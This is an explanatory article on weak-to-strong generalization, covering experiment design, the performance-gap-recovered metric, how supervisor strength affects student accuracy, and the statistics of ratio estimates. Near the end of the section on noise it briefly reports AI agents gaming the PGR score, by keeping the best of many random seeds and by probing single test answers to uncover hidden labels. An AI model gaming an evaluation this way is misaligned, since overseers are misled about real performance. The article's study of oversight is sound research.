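# How Supervisor Strength Affects Weak-to-Strong Generalization

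## The experiment that fixes the student and varies the supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model, trained on the answers of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the less capable model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in experiments at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family. The less capable model is the weak supervisor, its answers are the weak labels, and the more capable model is the strong student. Some of the weak labels are wrong, and the training data doesn't mark which ones. How much the student gains depends partly on the supervisor's accuracy, which can range from barely better than guessing to almost as high as the student could ever reach.

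Research on weak-to-strong generalization comes from AI safety. Developers shape AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the highly rated ones. This works only if the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people could not reliably check for safety or faithfulness to the user's instructions. To study that situation in advance, they used a small model in place of the person. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compare the small model, once trained on the task, to people, who have limited ability but the right values, and the large model to a superhuman system that is powerful but not yet aligned. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*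 (2026) also uses a small model in place of the person.

The substitution works with any pair of models and any task with known answers, and experiments run quickly because they need no human raters. Since researchers have the correct answers, they can also measure how far the student falls short, which they could not do on a task beyond human ability.

Burns and colleagues listed two ways the analogy may make the results look too optimistic. Future systems may be very good at predicting human judgements, so they may reproduce human mistakes more readily than a large model reproduces a small model's. Today's models have also seen many of the test tasks in some form in their training text, which may make the right answers easier to draw out. People and small models could also make different types of error, so they might affect a student differently even if they were equally accurate.

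### Three models and two halves of a dataset

Burns and colleagues started with a correctly labeled dataset and split it in half, keeping related examples (such as several candidate answers to one question) in the same half.

1. They took a small pretrained model, one that had already learned from a large body of text, and finetuned it on the first half with the correct labels. Finetuning means further training on a particular task. The result is the weak supervisor.
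2. They ran the supervisor on the second half and recorded its predictions. These are the weak labels.
3. They finetuned a large pretrained model on the second half, using the weak labels in place of the correct ones. This is the strong student.
4. They finetuned another copy of the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

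A separate test set with correct labels measures the accuracy of all three models. The supervisor labels only examples outside its training data, because models tend to do unusually well on examples whose answers they have already seen, and such labels would hide the supervisor's normal error rate. In Xue and colleagues' formal version, the ceiling model trains on the same examples as the student, so the two runs differ in their labels.

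Most of the 2023 experiments used 22 language datasets, which the researchers converted to yes-or-no questions. They also used chess puzzles (50,000 for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing) and a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. On the language datasets, they decided when to stop training by checking the student against held-out weak labels, because checking against correct labels would have used information that isn't available in the real situation.

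The design has changed little since. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three models. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues pair a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 4-billion-parameter one on three tasks: judging chat replies, mathematical answers and code. They chose the smaller model partly because it beats random guessing on all three.

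### Measuring what the student gains

Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing. Burns and colleagues balanced the two classes in their language datasets, so chance there is 0.50. In chess, the model must produce one move out of many legal ones, so chance is far lower. Supervisor strength is where the supervisor's accuracy on the task falls between chance and the strong ceiling. In a hypothetical task with a ceiling of 0.90, a supervisor at 0.52 would be near-chance, one at 0.70 mid-strength, and one at 0.88 near-peer.

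Weak labels come in two forms. A hard label is a single answer, such as "yes". A soft label is a probability, such as a 0.55 chance of "yes". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both become a hard "yes", which discards the supervisor's greater doubt about the first. Burns and colleagues trained on soft labels for the language tasks and hard labels for chess, where the label was the supervisor's most likely move.

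This example, again with invented numbers, illustrates the remaining measures. On 1,000 balanced yes-or-no test questions, the supervisor answers 600 correctly, the student 780 and the ceiling model 900.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Supervisor wrong | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The absolute gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, here 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, divides that gain by the largest gain the ceiling allows:

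PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor) = 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60

A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. The ratio is hard to interpret when the supervisor is close to the ceiling, because the denominator is then small.

The copy rate is the share of the supervisor's errors on which the student gives the same wrong answer. The student in the table repeats 160 of the 400 errors, so its copy rate is 0.40. Training can also make the student worse on questions the supervisor answered correctly. The student gets 60 of those 600 questions wrong, a share of 0.10.

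For yes-or-no tasks these quantities determine the student's accuracy exactly. Let W be the supervisor's accuracy, c the copy rate and b the share of correctly labelled items that the student gets wrong. Then the student's accuracy S is

S = W(1 − b) + (1 − W)(1 − c)

The first term is the share of answers that the supervisor gets right and the student keeps, and the second is the share that the supervisor gets wrong and the student corrects. With W = 0.60, b = 0.10 and c = 0.40, S = 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78. The identity requires a task with two classes, so that rejecting a wrong answer guarantees the right one. In chess, a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and play a different bad move. The identity also doesn't apply to EleutherAI's figures, because they measure how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, not the share of answers it gets right.

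Subtracting W from both sides gives the absolute gain:

S − W = (1 − W)(1 − c) − Wb

A stronger supervisor leaves the student fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to get wrong. Suppose b and c stay at 0.10 and 0.40 while W rises to 0.88. The student then scores 0.792 + 0.072 = 0.864, which is below its supervisor. In real students, b and c may change with supervisor strength, and how they change determines the shape of the whole curve. We can't work out b and c from accuracy figures alone.

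Burns and colleagues measured both, as the rate at which student and supervisor agree on questions the supervisor answers correctly (1 − b) and on questions it gets wrong (c). They also reported overall agreement, which in the example is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. On a yes-or-no task, accuracy exceeds agreement by (1 − W)(1 − 2c), so the student matches the truth more often than it matches its training labels exactly when its copy rate, c, is below one half. Burns and colleagues saw this in a handful of settings, where they had added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers.

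Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, divide test questions more finely, by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each answer correctly. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks, students averaged 71.9% accuracy on questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, a copy rate of about 0.28 on those questions. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, students still averaged 42.2%, so some of the supervisor's knowledge had reached the student even where training on correct labels had failed to produce the right answer. The strong ceiling is therefore a reference point that a student could in principle exceed.

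### Four ways to make a supervisor stronger

The most common way to vary supervisor strength is to change the size of the supervising model. Burns and colleagues did this with models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the strong model fixed and changes the weak one, and the student improves as the supervisor's capacity grows. Theorists also vary size in small networks. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) set a model's strength by its width, the number of units in its hidden layer.

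A researcher can also strengthen the supervisor by training the same model on more correctly labelled examples. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why this differs from using a better model. Its analysis treats finetuning as a form of linear regression and splits the supervisor's error into two parts. One comes from noise in the supervisor's n training examples and scales as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions its features occupy, so doubling the examples halves this part. The other arises because the supervisor's features cannot express the correct answer exactly. More examples do not reduce it, and removing it takes better features. The student inherits the noise that lies in features it shares with the supervisor, but averages away much of the rest when it has enough weak labels. In a dataset of fixed size, giving the supervisor more examples also leaves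 fewer for the student.

The other two methods give tighter control. In the first, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions. Each supervisor used only the first k features, while the student used all of them, so raising k made the supervisor stronger. In the second, which served as a comparison, they used no supervising model and flipped correct labels at random until the labels' accuracy matched that of each restricted classifier.

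Although the labels in these two experiments were equally accurate, students trained on the restricted classifiers' labels improved little on their supervisors, whereas those trained on randomly flipped labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. Burns and colleagues then added random flips to the labels of a 300-feature supervisor. The student was roughly as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had removed the added noise but kept most of the supervisor's own mistakes, which followed a pattern in features that the student also had.

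In terms of the identity, supervisors with the same W can produce different values of b and c. Burns and colleagues likewise found that PGR varied widely when they finetuned full language models on several sets of labels with equal error rates. One set came from a real weak model. The others had labels flipped at random, on the longest or shortest inputs, or on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct.

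In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a version of this for linear students judged by squared error. Such a student can represent only some patterns. It inherits the part of the supervisor's error that falls within those patterns and filters out the rest. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 when the largest component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when it lies inside. Their experiments are all synthetic, and they leave open how often accuracy is misleading in practice. Goel and colleagues offer some evidence from real language models, where students gained more when their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's, even after adjusting for the accuracy gap between them (a partial correlation of −0.35). The correlation is modest, and they do not claim that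 it establishes a cause.

A curve of student accuracy against supervisor accuracy therefore depends on how the supervisors were produced. Flipping labels produces a curve that shows how the amount of label noise affects the student. When the supervisors are larger and larger models, the curve mixes two changes, because the larger models make fewer errors and may also make different ones.

### Why varying the student is a different experiment

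When every supervisor's labels are used to train the same pretrained student, the student's ceiling and its zero-shot accuracy (its accuracy before any training on weak labels) stay fixed, so differences in the outcome come from the labels. Keeping the supervisor and using a larger student also changes the gap between supervisor and ceiling, but the student's ceiling, zero-shot accuracy and tendency to copy errors can all change at once. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the same supervisor's errors. The same gap can also occur with supervisors of different strengths. In invented figures, a supervisor at 0.60 with a ceiling of 0.80 and one at 0.70 with a ceiling of 0.90 both have a gap of 0.20.

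Their results show that the size of the gap between supervisor and student does not determine PGR by itself. On the language tasks, PGR rose with supervisor size, which narrows the gap, but also with student size, which widens it. On chess puzzles, PGR rose with supervisor size and fell with student size.

The two experiments also correspond to different worries about AI. Fixing the supervisor imitates a future in which AI systems keep improving while the people who oversee them do not. Fixing the student imitates the position of a developer who already has a system and must decide how much to spend on better oversight, through more expert raters, more time per judgement or better tools. Burns and colleagues drew their main plots for the first purpose, with student size on the horizontal axis and a separate line for each supervisor. The fixed-student comparison can be read from the same plots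 by choosing one student size and comparing the lines there, from the weakest supervisor to the strongest.

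## Student accuracy across the range of supervisor strength

A better supervisor can help a fixed student in three senses. The student may become more accurate, beat its supervisor by a wider margin, or recover a larger share of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling. The same experiment can support one of these claims and contradict another.

A single number, r, separates them. Take two supervisors of the same student, and let r be the difference between the two students' accuracies divided by the difference between the two supervisors' accuracies. It gives the points of student accuracy that come with each extra point of supervisor accuracy. As the supervisor improves,

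- student accuracy rises if r is above 0;
- PGR rises if r is above 1 minus the PGR under the weaker supervisor;
- absolute gain rises if r is above 1.

Suppose the ceiling is 0.90 and a supervisor at 0.60 produces a student at 0.72, for a gain of 0.12 and a PGR of 0.40. A supervisor at 0.70 then replaces the first one. If the new student reaches 0.75, it is more accurate than the old one, but the gain falls to 0.05 and PGR to 0.25. If it reaches 0.80, PGR rises to 0.50, but the gain still falls, to 0.10. The gain grows only if the new student passes 0.82.

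As the supervisor gets stronger, a rising gain implies a rising PGR, and a rising PGR implies a more accurate student, as long as PGR stays between 0 and 1. Neither implication holds in reverse. The gain can't rise across the whole range, because a student that stays below its ceiling can gain no more than the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and that ceiling, which shrinks as the supervisor improves.

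### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling in 2023

The study by Burns and colleagues still covers the widest range of supervisor sizes. It used base models, which are pretrained but not tuned further, with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. The results below come from plain finetuning on the weak labels.

On the 22 language tasks, students' performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 0.20 even when they had many orders of magnitude more compute than their supervisors. PGR rose with supervisor size. The median across tasks was about 0.25 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For the largest students, PGR was often above 0.50.

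If PGR rises as the supervisor gets stronger, the student's accuracy must rise too, which sets a lower bound on r. On a task where PGR starts at 0.25 and increases, student accuracy must rise by more than 0.75 points for each extra point of supervisor accuracy. (The published figures are medians over tasks, so this holds only roughly for the group.) Rising PGR doesn't show whether the absolute gain rose. In another invented example with a ceiling of 0.90, a supervisor at 0.60 with a PGR of 0.25 yields a gain of 0.075, while a supervisor at 0.80 with a PGR of 0.50 yields a gain of only 0.05.

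On chess puzzles, by contrast, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, so the students were about as accurate as the models that had labelled their data. With these supervisors, making the student larger barely changed its accuracy. PGR increased substantially with supervisor size and could exceed 0.40 when the gap between supervisor and student was small.

On chess, the PGR figures imply that the absolute gain was largest somewhere inside the range. PGR starts at zero and can rise from there only if r is above 1, so the gain must grow at first as the supervisor improves. It must shrink again once the supervisor gets close to the ceiling. Burns and colleagues don't report where the gain peaked, and they plot their curves against supervisor size, so the peak is hard to place on a scale of accuracy. A student with a low gain may also have become worse in training, since some students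 with much weaker supervisors did worse on the puzzles than the same model before finetuning.

The third task, reward modeling, is the closest to how developers train assistants. A reward model predicts which of two replies to a user a human rater would prefer, and developers then use its scores in reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues used the comparison data that had been used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute.

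When PGR is low, student accuracy depends heavily on the supervisor. If PGR stays at 0.10 whatever the supervisor, r is 0.90, and a supervisor who is ten points more accurate produces a student who is nine points more accurate. The student's gain over the supervisor therefore shrinks slowly as the supervisor improves. A developer who paid for better raters would see most of the improvement in the model. On a task with a PGR of 0.80 throughout, the same ten-point improvement would raise student accuracy by only two points.

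Differences between the three curves may come from the training recipe as well as the task. The language students trained for two passes over the data, with early stopping. The chess students trained for five passes and the reward models for one, both without early stopping.

The stopping point matters more for weak supervisors than for strong ones. In the reward modeling runs, students close to their supervisors in strength generally kept improving throughout training. Students far above their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse well before the end of a single pass as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. To estimate how much this lowers performance, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to choose the best stopping point. This raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modeling. On language tasks, it raised PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end and by 0.10 compared with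 using weak labels to choose the stopping point. For a fixed student, a weaker supervisor means a larger gap, so measured accuracy probably falls further below the best attainable accuracy with weak supervisors than with strong ones. This could account for some of the rise in PGR with supervisor size.

Two variations suggest that the upward trend in student accuracy doesn't depend on finetuning the whole model. In one, Burns and colleagues kept the student's weights fixed and put five weakly labelled examples in its prompt. Averaged over seven language tasks, the student's answers improved with stronger supervisors, as they did with finetuning. In the other, they froze both models and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. Accuracy was lower than with full finetuning, but the trends were similar.

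### Later measurements with open models

The most useful later figures come from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab that is mainly about a new training method. As a baseline, it includes plain finetuning of one student, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B, under two supervisors, the weaker GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019) and the stronger Qwen-1.8B. The tasks are SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (everyday reasoning about a short text), with up to 20,000 examples each.

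The table compares these results with the average result of Goel and colleagues, who added the confidence term to plain finetuning, and with the result of a 2023 image classification experiment.

| Source | Task | Student | Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Strong ceiling (%) | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | SciQ | Qwen-14B | GPT-2 | 64.70 | 77.90 | 93.40 | 13.20 | 0.46 |
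| | SciQ | Qwen-14B | Qwen-1.8B | 83.80 | 88.10 | 93.40 | 4.30 | 0.45 |
| | BoolQ | Qwen-14B | GPT-2 | 64.91 | 65.89 | 89.91 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| | BoolQ | Qwen-14B | Qwen-1.8B | 78.92 | 80.85 | 89.91 | 1.93 | 0.18 |
| | CosmosQA | Qwen-14B | GPT-2 | 67.17 | 71.99 | 89.72 | 4.82 | 0.21 |
| | CosmosQA | Qwen-14B | Qwen-1.8B | 79.13 | 81.37 | 89.72 | 2.24 | 0.21 |
| Goel and colleagues | 15 language tasks, average | three models, 7–9B | four models, 1–3B | 79.2 | 82.5 | 86.3 | 3.3 | 0.46 |
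| Burns and colleagues | ImageNet | DINO ResNet50 | AlexNet | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| | ImageNet | DINO ViT-B/8 | AlexNet | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 0.42 |

On all three Qwen-14B tasks, the stronger supervisor produced the more accurate student. The gain fell by two thirds on SciQ and by more than half on CosmosQA, but roughly doubled on BoolQ. PGR hardly changed on SciQ and CosmosQA, but rose more than fourfold on BoolQ.

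Each extra point of supervisor accuracy came with r = 0.53 extra points of student accuracy on SciQ, 0.78 on CosmosQA and 1.07 on BoolQ. On SciQ, the student under GPT-2 was already 13 points above its supervisor, which left less room for a better supervisor to improve it. On BoolQ, the student's accuracy stayed close to its supervisor's. This resembles the weak end of the chess curve, where students also gained almost nothing from poor labels.

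The steady PGR on two of these tasks doesn't match the rise in median PGR that Burns and colleagues found. But three tasks are too few to overturn a pattern across 22, and the supervisors differ in more than strength. Qwen-1.8B, unlike GPT-2, belongs to the same family as the student. Models from one family may share more mistakes, which could hold the student back under the stronger supervisor. If so, a stronger supervisor from another family would have given a higher PGR. The BoolQ gains are also small, so the doubling there reflects a difference of about one point, and the published accuracies have no error bars.

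*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend on preference data, with each student becoming more accurate as its supervisor grew. The models were trained to pick the less harmful of two replies. They included four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, a family of open models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

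However, their supervisors were all very accurate. After training on correct labels, the smallest Pythia model scored 92.45% and the smallest GPT-2 model 90.95%, both more than four fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score. Because the experiment covers only the top of the range, it can't show whether reward modeling's low PGR in 2023 carries over to open models with poor supervisors. Its results are also plotted as curves, which show the direction of the trend more clearly than the size of the gain.

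*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar result using its own training method rather than plain finetuning. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. Because the student was the same in both cases, the larger improvement means that its final performance was also better. The student may not have gained more over its supervisor, though, since the larger supervisor presumably began closer to the student's level.

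Most other recent experiments can't show how student accuracy changes with supervisor strength because they use a single supervisor. EleutherAI used one pair of models and found positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the models left room for improvement, though its default training objective also included a confidence term. Anthropic also used a single supervisor in its tests on chat replies, mathematics and code. After the researchers removed patterns that would let a model guess the labels, most standard methods reached a PGR of only about 0.20. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four of the most promising methods. These results extend the evidence to harder reasoning tasks.

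The ImageNet rows have the reverse limitation, with one supervisor and two students. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled 40,000 pictures, and Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of two newer models. Both models had been pretrained on unlabelled images, so the students couldn't have already learned the classes from labelled examples. The student with the higher ceiling gained more points but had a lower PGR. Because the supervisor never changed, we can't tell from this experiment whether a better image classifier would have taught either student more.

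### When a stronger supervisor gives a worse student

In the accuracy comparisons above, a stronger supervisor never made the student less accurate. In theory it could, because a student inherits only part of its supervisor's error. For the linear students that Li and Cai analyse, the squared error is that inherited part plus the error the student would make even with correct labels.

In one of their constructed examples, the three measures diverge. The correct answer is ½u + v, where u, v and a third quantity z are independent and each equal to +1 or −1 at random. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it has a mean squared error of 1 even with perfect labels. The first supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, which differs from the correct answer by 1.5u + z and gives an error of 3.25. The student can represent this difference and reproduces all of it, so it ends with an error of 4.25,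 worse than its supervisor. The second supervisor predicts −2u + z − v and has an error of 11.25. The student drops the v term and ends with an error of 8.25. The better supervisor produces the better student, but the reduction in error from supervisor to student is −1 with the better supervisor and 3 with the worse one.

With the same target and student but two new supervisors, the order of the students reverses, and the weaker supervisor produces the better student. One supervisor predicts 2u + v. Its error is 2.25, and the student inherits all of it, ending with an error of 3.25. The other predicts ½u + 4v. Its error is 9, four times as large, but the student inherits none of it and ends with an error of 1. This reversal requires nearly all of the worse supervisor's extra error to lie outside what the student can learn. Language models of increasing size may or may not differ in this way,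 and a student that finetunes all its weights can represent far more than this linear one.

A bound proved by Yao and colleagues also allows reversals in classification, where the stronger supervisor has the weaker student. They measure errors and disagreement as divergences between predicted probabilities. The student's error can differ from its supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models, so it must fall within a band centred on the supervisor's error. The better of two supervisors must therefore have the better student unless their bands overlap. Overlap is more likely when the bands are wide or the supervisors are similar in strength.

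Burns and colleagues summarised the language results as medians, which could conceal some reversals, where a more accurate supervisor produces a less accurate student. A median over 22 tasks can rise while student accuracy falls on one of them. On some of their datasets, larger models also did worse even after training on correct labels. A larger supervisor on such a task can be less accurate than a smaller one, so a drop in student accuracy there wouldn't count as a reversal. Distinguishing the two cases requires plotting student accuracy against supervisor accuracy separately for each task.

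Yao and colleagues measured students' calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. As the supervisor grew, the student's accuracy kept improving, but its calibration error first fell and then rose. They suggest that two effects compete, since larger supervisors can be less well calibrated themselves, but the student also disagrees with them less. This could matter for a reward model or safety classifier, since a developer may act on its confidence as well as its answer.

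They also found that the largest GPT-2 model scored below its supervisor's 90.95% after extra passes over labels from that supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model. The supervisor was unchanged, and the longer training caused the drop. Comparing supervisors across studies therefore requires caution, because a change in training length alone can turn a gain into a loss.

### Which supervisor strengths have been measured

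The 2023 experiments use supervisors of many sizes, spaced along a scale of compute, but they cover the range of supervisor accuracy much less thoroughly because equal steps in compute don't give equal steps in accuracy. On an easy task, several supervisors may have similar accuracies near the maximum, and on a hard task, several may be near chance.

For Qwen-14B, taking chance as 50%, GPT-2 was between 34% and 43% of the way from chance to the ceiling on the three tasks, and Qwen-1.8B was between 72% and 78%. Both are mid-strength supervisors, but the middle of the range, between the two, has no supervisor. Two points can show that the student improved overall, but they can't show a bend or a dip. Goel and colleagues had four supervisors, which averaged about 80% of the way from chance to the ceiling, but they report results pooled over all four, so their published averages don't fill the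 gap.

Near-peer supervisors appear mainly in preference experiments, such as those of Yao and colleagues. Near-chance supervisors are even rarer. Apart from the smallest models of 2023, supervisors in open-model experiments with published accuracies start at about 65% on yes-or-no tasks. Small models often exceed that after training on thousands of correct labels, so an experimenter who wants a supervisor at 52% has to weaken one deliberately or find a harder task.

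The recent students are also small by the standards of the original study. EleutherAI placed its supervisor and student on that study's compute scale by assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Under those assumptions, its 8-billion-parameter student corresponds to a model with about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute and 256 times its supervisor's. The conversion is rough because newer models are trained on far more text for their size. Still, the widest gaps between supervisor and student have been measured in detail only on OpenAI's models.

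## Performance gap recovered at the two ends of the range

PGR puts tasks with different ceilings on one scale. A student at 75% with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 90% has recovered half the gap, as has a student at 60% with a supervisor at 50% and a ceiling of 70%. PGR is well suited to comparing training methods, where the supervisor and ceiling stay the same, but changing the supervisor changes the gap that PGR divides by. With a ceiling of 90%, one extra point of student accuracy adds 0.03 to PGR if the supervisor is at 55% and 0.50 if the supervisor is at 88%.

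### Small errors near the ceiling

Let S, W and C be the measured accuracies of the student, the supervisor and the ceiling model, so that PGR = (S − W)/(C − W). All three are estimates from a limited number of test questions. A small error in one of them changes PGR by roughly that error multiplied by

- 1/(C − W) for the student;
- −(1 − PGR)/(C − W) for the supervisor;
- −PGR/(C − W) for the ceiling model.

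When PGR is between 0 and 1, an error in the student's accuracy changes it more than an equal error in the supervisor's accuracy or the ceiling. The effect of a student error grows without limit as the supervisor's accuracy approaches the ceiling.

The standard error of an accuracy is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. When each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy of p on n questions (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

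On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions with a ceiling of 90%, a supervisor at 55% and a student at 72.5% give a PGR of 0.50. The student's standard error is 1.4 points, and a change of that size moves PGR by 0.04. A supervisor at 88% and a student at 89% also give a PGR of 0.50. The student's standard error is then only 1.0 point, but a change of that size moves PGR by about 0.5, enough to bring it to roughly 0 or 1.

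Including the uncertainty in W and C raises the standard error of PGR to 0.05 with the 55% supervisor and 0.61 with the 88% supervisor. A standard error of 0.10 would require about 230 questions with the weaker supervisor and about 37,000 with the stronger one.

Those totals assume that each model answers its own random sample of questions. Experimenters usually give all three models the same test, which reduces the uncertainty. If the test has many easy questions, all three accuracies rise and the differences between them change little. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference between two models' accuracies is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so the noise shrinks as the models become more likely to miss the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison in general and notes that the noise could fall to zero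 if two models' scores were perfectly correlated.

The same idea works for PGR. Each model scores 1 on a question it gets right and 0 on one it gets wrong. If these scores are s, w and c, the standard error of PGR is approximately the standard deviation of s − (1 − PGR)w − PGR × c across questions, divided by √n and by C − W. If the scores of each pair of models in the 88% example have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.61 to 0.43, but the experimenter would still need about 18,000 questions to reduce it to 0.10.

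These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, and items that share a question aren't independent. On three benchmarks with related questions, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made standard errors between 1.1 and 3 times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

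None of this accounts for the randomness of training. Finetuning the same student again with a different random seed gives a slightly different accuracy. When Wen and colleagues set a team of AI agents to find methods that raise PGR, some agents exploited this variation by training with many random seeds and keeping the best result. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether PGR rose or fell, which revealed the hidden correct label.

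### When the gap may be zero

If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small enough, even the standard error of PGR becomes misleading. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that a ratio has no finite mean or variance if its denominator is normally distributed. This matters little when the denominator is far from zero, but the usual approximations fail when it is close to zero.

Fieller's method (1940) avoids the problem by testing each possible value of the ratio. For PGR, a value such as 0.3 would pass if (S − W) − 0.3 × (C − W) were close enough to zero to be explained by noise. The confidence set contains every value that passes. When the gap, C − W, isn't significantly different from zero, the set has no upper or lower limit.

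In the 88% example, the gap is 2 points. If the models answer separate samples of questions, the gap's standard error is 1.4 points, and the 95% confidence set for PGR contains every real number. If they answer the same questions and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the set runs from −3.7 to 3.4. The usual approximation, PGR plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.34 to 1.34, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

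*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) suggests that the main reason researchers avoid Fieller's method is that its results don't look like normal confidence intervals. But any method that always returns finite limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount. This includes the ordinary bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio on many random resamples of the data. Franz describes a version that resamples Fieller's test statistic instead and does not have this fault.

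### Published results with small gaps

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) used three supervisors for one student, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As supervisor accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.8% to 59.5%, student accuracy after plain finetuning rose from 29.0% to 42.4% to 61.3%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from 0.08 to 0.22, then fell to 0.15.

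The test had 1,319 questions. If the models' scores are independent, the standard errors of the three PGRs are about 0.04, 0.05 and 0.14. The rise from 0.08 to 0.22 is therefore probably real, but the later fall could easily be noise, so these three points are not good evidence that PGR peaks at a particular supervisor strength.

On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the supervisor Gemma-2b scored 11.6% and its student 10.0%, a PGR of −0.26. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that plain finetuning is inadequate for hard reasoning. The test had 500 questions, so the student answered eight fewer correctly than its supervisor. The standard error of this PGR is about 0.37, again treating the scores as independent, so the result doesn't show that the student was worse. Yang and colleagues concluded that the differences in PGR between supervisors "do not provide meaningful insights"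 and used accuracy for their main results.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) has the clearest example of PGR failing as the supervisor improves. Guo and Yang trained the same student, Llama3-8B, on labels from Llama2-7B and from the stronger Mistral-7B. The datasets cover commonsense inference (HellaSwag), knowledge of 57 subjects (MMLU), everyday ethical judgements (ETHICS) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives their results for plain finetuning. The error ratio is the student's error rate divided by the supervisor's, so a value below 1 means the student did better.

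| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Strong ceiling (%) | Gain (points) | PGR | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama2-7B | 80.1 | 78.6 | 89.1 | −1.5 | −0.17 | 1.08 |
| | Mistral-7B | 89.4 | 86.6 | 89.1 | −2.8 | undefined | 1.26 |
| MMLU | Llama2-7B | 40.4 | 44.8 | 60.9 | 4.4 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| | Mistral-7B | 57.9 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
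| ETHICS | Llama2-7B | 79.0 | 60.5 | 86.5 | −18.5 | −2.44 | 1.88 |
| | Mistral-7B | 89.4 | 66.9 | 86.5 | −22.5 | undefined | 3.12 |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7B | 5.8 | 7.1 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| | Mistral-7B | 11.6 | 9.2 | 12.6 | −2.4 | −2.43 | 1.03 |

The student was more accurate with the stronger supervisor, Mistral-7B, on all four datasets. PGR rose on one dataset, fell sharply on GSM8K, and became undefined on the other two, where Mistral-7B scored above the student's ceiling. On GSM8K, the student improved by 2.1 points, but its PGR fell by 2.6 because the gap between supervisor and ceiling had shrunk to one point.

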